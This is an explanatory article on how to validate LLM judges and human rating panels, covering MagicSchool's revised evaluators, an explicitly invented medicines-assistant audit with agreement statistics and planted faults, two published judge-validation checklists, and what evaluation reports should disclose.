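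For most evaluators, MagicSchool began running the same judge three to five times on each response and flagging it only if every run found a failure. It also gave some evaluators a different judge model and softened most of the rubrics, for example by telling judges to pass a response if the violation was a judgment call.

On 2,482 test cases, the original evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were right, and the revised evaluators raised 88, of which 43 (49%) were right.

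The voting rule probably contributed little to this improvement. In an early test on three evaluators, the team kept the rubric fixed and required three runs to agree instead of relying on one. This cut flags by about 40% on average. If the same cut had applied to all 4,002 flags without losing any correct ones, about 2,400 would have remained, and only 1% of them would have been right. Independent mistakes would almost never have occurred in all three runs, so the judges must have been repeating most of their mistakes.

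Five of the final evaluators run only once, so voting can't explain their results. One of them checks reading level, and its flag rate fell from 11.3% to zero. Two others, which look for truncated and malformed responses, produced 30 of the 43 correct flags. Voting also can't explain why the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, because requiring more runs to agree can only remove flags. Rohlfs and colleagues see the rubric changes as the main cause, though they did not test the three changes separately. They also audited the two sets of flags differently, using fixed rules for part of the first set and checking all of the second by hand.

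An evaluator can avoid false alarms by flagging almost nothing, so the team also tested the evaluators on 570 synthetic cases with severe, unambiguous failures. The worst evaluator had caught 73% of the cases written for it before the changes, and afterward every evaluator caught all of its cases. But each evaluator had only 12 to 79 cases, so at 95% confidence, the true miss rate on such cases could still be as high as 26.5% for the evaluator with the fewest cases and 4.6% for the one with the most.

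The severe cases also leave out the failures that a unanimous rule is most likely to miss. If one run catches a borderline failure 70% of the time, five independent runs will all catch it only 17% of the time. The team dropped cases that people found borderline or that people and LLM judges disagreed on, so the remaining ones were probably easier for the judges. It also rejected any version of its four most critical evaluators that missed a severe case, so the versions it chose had to catch them all. Nobody labelled all 2,482 test cases, so we don't know how many real failures the revised evaluators missed among them.

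MagicSchool can tolerate some misses because other safeguards operate while students use the product. Split votes go into a lower-priority record instead of the main queue, and Rohlfs and colleagues say this would be inappropriate for a front-line moderation system.

### An invented audit

The following audit is invented, including all the numbers. It starts from the medicines team's claim that 97% of its assistant's answers are safe. Suppose the grading form defined "acceptable" as safe for an adult to follow, and the five raters voted as follows:

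| Votes to pass | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 188 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The team first calculates chance-corrected agreement. The raters cast 33 fails among 1,000 votes, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.967² + 0.033² = 0.936. Observed agreement between pairs of raters is 0.977, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64. When one rater fails an answer, another rater also fails it 65% of the time.

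Next, a pharmacist from outside the panel writes 300 faulty answers, using the current national formulary. The team mixes these with ordinary answers and counts how many raters pass each one.

| Planted fault | Passed by 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Accepted by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold dose | 92 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 100 |
| Dangerous combination | 60 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 of 100 |
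| Dose above the current limit but within the old one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 of 100 |

Each rater misses 118 of the 300 faults, and the mean error correlation is 0.86. The five raters therefore count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.86), or 1.1, independent votes. Without the outdated dose limits, the correlation would be 0.37 and the panel would count as 2.0 votes, so the team has to report which faults it used.

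The team has to narrow its claim. It can't say that 97% of the answers are safe, because its panel accepts every answer that repeats the old limit. Requiring a unanimous pass would reduce the missed combinations from 12 to 3 but would not catch any of the outdated doses.

The team can still limit how often users would get the other two kinds of fault. Let F be the largest plausible share of answers that the panel fails, and m the largest plausible share of a given kind of fault that it accepts. The panel catches at least 1 − m of those faults, so they can occur in at most F / (1 − m) of all answers. At most m of them get through, so

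share of answers that have the fault and still pass ≤ F × m / (1 − m)

The panel failed 6 of 200 answers, so F is 6.4%. For tenfold doses, with no misses in 100, m is 3.6% and the limit is 0.24% of all answers. For dangerous combinations, with 12 misses, m is 20% and the limit is 1.6%. For outdated doses, m is 100%, so the formula divides by zero and the votes provide no limit. F and m are one-sided bounds at 97.5% confidence, so each limit holds with at least 95% confidence.

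The team then removes each rater in turn, counting ties as fails. Only the two answers that passed by three votes to two can change, and the number of passes ranges from 192 to 194, which is above the release threshold of 190.

Finally, the raters grade the 200 answers again with reworded instructions, and 9 verdicts change, a flip rate of 4.5%. Grading twice with the same version of the instructions, whether original or reworded, changes only 3 verdicts (1.5%), so about 3 percentage points of the flip rate are due to the wording. Seven verdicts change from pass to fail and two from fail to pass, leaving 189 passes, so the assistant now misses the release threshold by one answer.

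The team can therefore report that the panel accepted 189 to 194 of the 200 answers, depending on the raters and the wording. Under the original instructions, at most about 0.24% of answers would pass with a tenfold dose in them, and at most about 1.6% with a dangerous combination. Both percentages assume that real faults are as easy to catch as the planted ones and that future questions resemble the 200. The team can't claim that doses are within current limits until somebody looks them up. It also can't claim that the assistant reliably meets the release threshold.

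### Two published checklists

Norman and colleagues, whose comparison of 21 judges found large gaps between raw agreement and kappa, propose five steps for validating an LLM judge before deployment:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and report how far the judge's rate of choosing the first answer is from 50%.
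3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with stored responses turned off.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If its self-agreement is above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

Google published guidance on the same problem in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends that teams check whether a judge scores the same output consistently, measure its agreement with human experts using a chance-corrected statistic, and use more than one judge. Teams can give each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, or have at least two different models assess the same output.

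Both recommend repeated runs and chance-corrected agreement. Norman and colleagues' steps are easier to check because they include specific numbers, but two of the five apply only to comparisons between pairs of answers. The last step's limit is also loose, since a judge that chose the first answer 59% of the time would meet it. Temperature zero isn't always available. Rohlfs and colleagues used the providers' default settings partly because users can no longer set GPT-5's temperature.

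Liao and colleagues found that judges are more lenient about a rule when it appears in a long list, which fits Google's advice to give each judge one criterion. But false alarms add up across separate checks, as they did at MagicSchool, where 84% of the test cases were originally flagged by at least one of the 21 evaluators, each of which checked for a single failure.

Lagonsin reports that Google also recommends using consensus between models to spot problems without immediate human review. This is risky if the models share mistakes, which neither checklist, as described, requires a team to measure. Norman and colleagues' benchmark of correct answers might reveal a weak judge, but it wouldn't cover the medicines assistant's outdated dose limit unless somebody had added a case for it. The medicines panel could therefore follow both checklists and still approve every dose based on that limit.

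### What a report must state

A reader first needs to know who the raters were. For people, this includes their training, the references they rely on and any stake in the result. For LLM judges, it includes the exact model, its settings and the number of runs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) is a good example. It names its three judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7), gives their reasoning settings and output limits, and says that failed or invalid judgments got up to three attempts. If the judges disagreed on any label, GPT-6 Astra decided the case. A reader can therefore tell that GPT-6 Astra never reviewed cases on which the three judges agreed, and that it came from the same company as GPT-6.1 Sol.

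The report should also reproduce what the raters saw, including the full instructions, any reference material and any grades from other raters. It should say whether they judged each rule alone or as part of a list. MagicSchool treats its rubrics as a trade secret and has published only excerpts, so outsiders can't check whether the softened versions still describe the failures that matter to schools.

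The most useful thing to publish is each rater's vote on each item. With only the six vote counts in the invented audit, a reader can recalculate Fleiss' kappa or apply a different voting rule, but can't repeat the leave-one-out test, which requires knowing who cast each vote. The team should include refusals and missing answers and explain how the voting rule treated them. If it gave correlated judges less weight, as Amazon Science recommends, it should publish the weights too.

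Dissenting raters' reasons should appear next to their votes. In the audit, four answers each passed by four votes to one. If one of the dissenters wrote that the dose was unsafe for people with kidney disease, a reader could check that objection even though it was outvoted.

The team should report every test it ran, including those that weakened its claim, with the number of items and the number of errors or changed verdicts for each. It should state how many rubrics, judges and voting rules it tried, and whether it chose among them using the same items on which it reports the result. MagicSchool chose its settings on the same 2,482 cases it used for its reported result, as Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.
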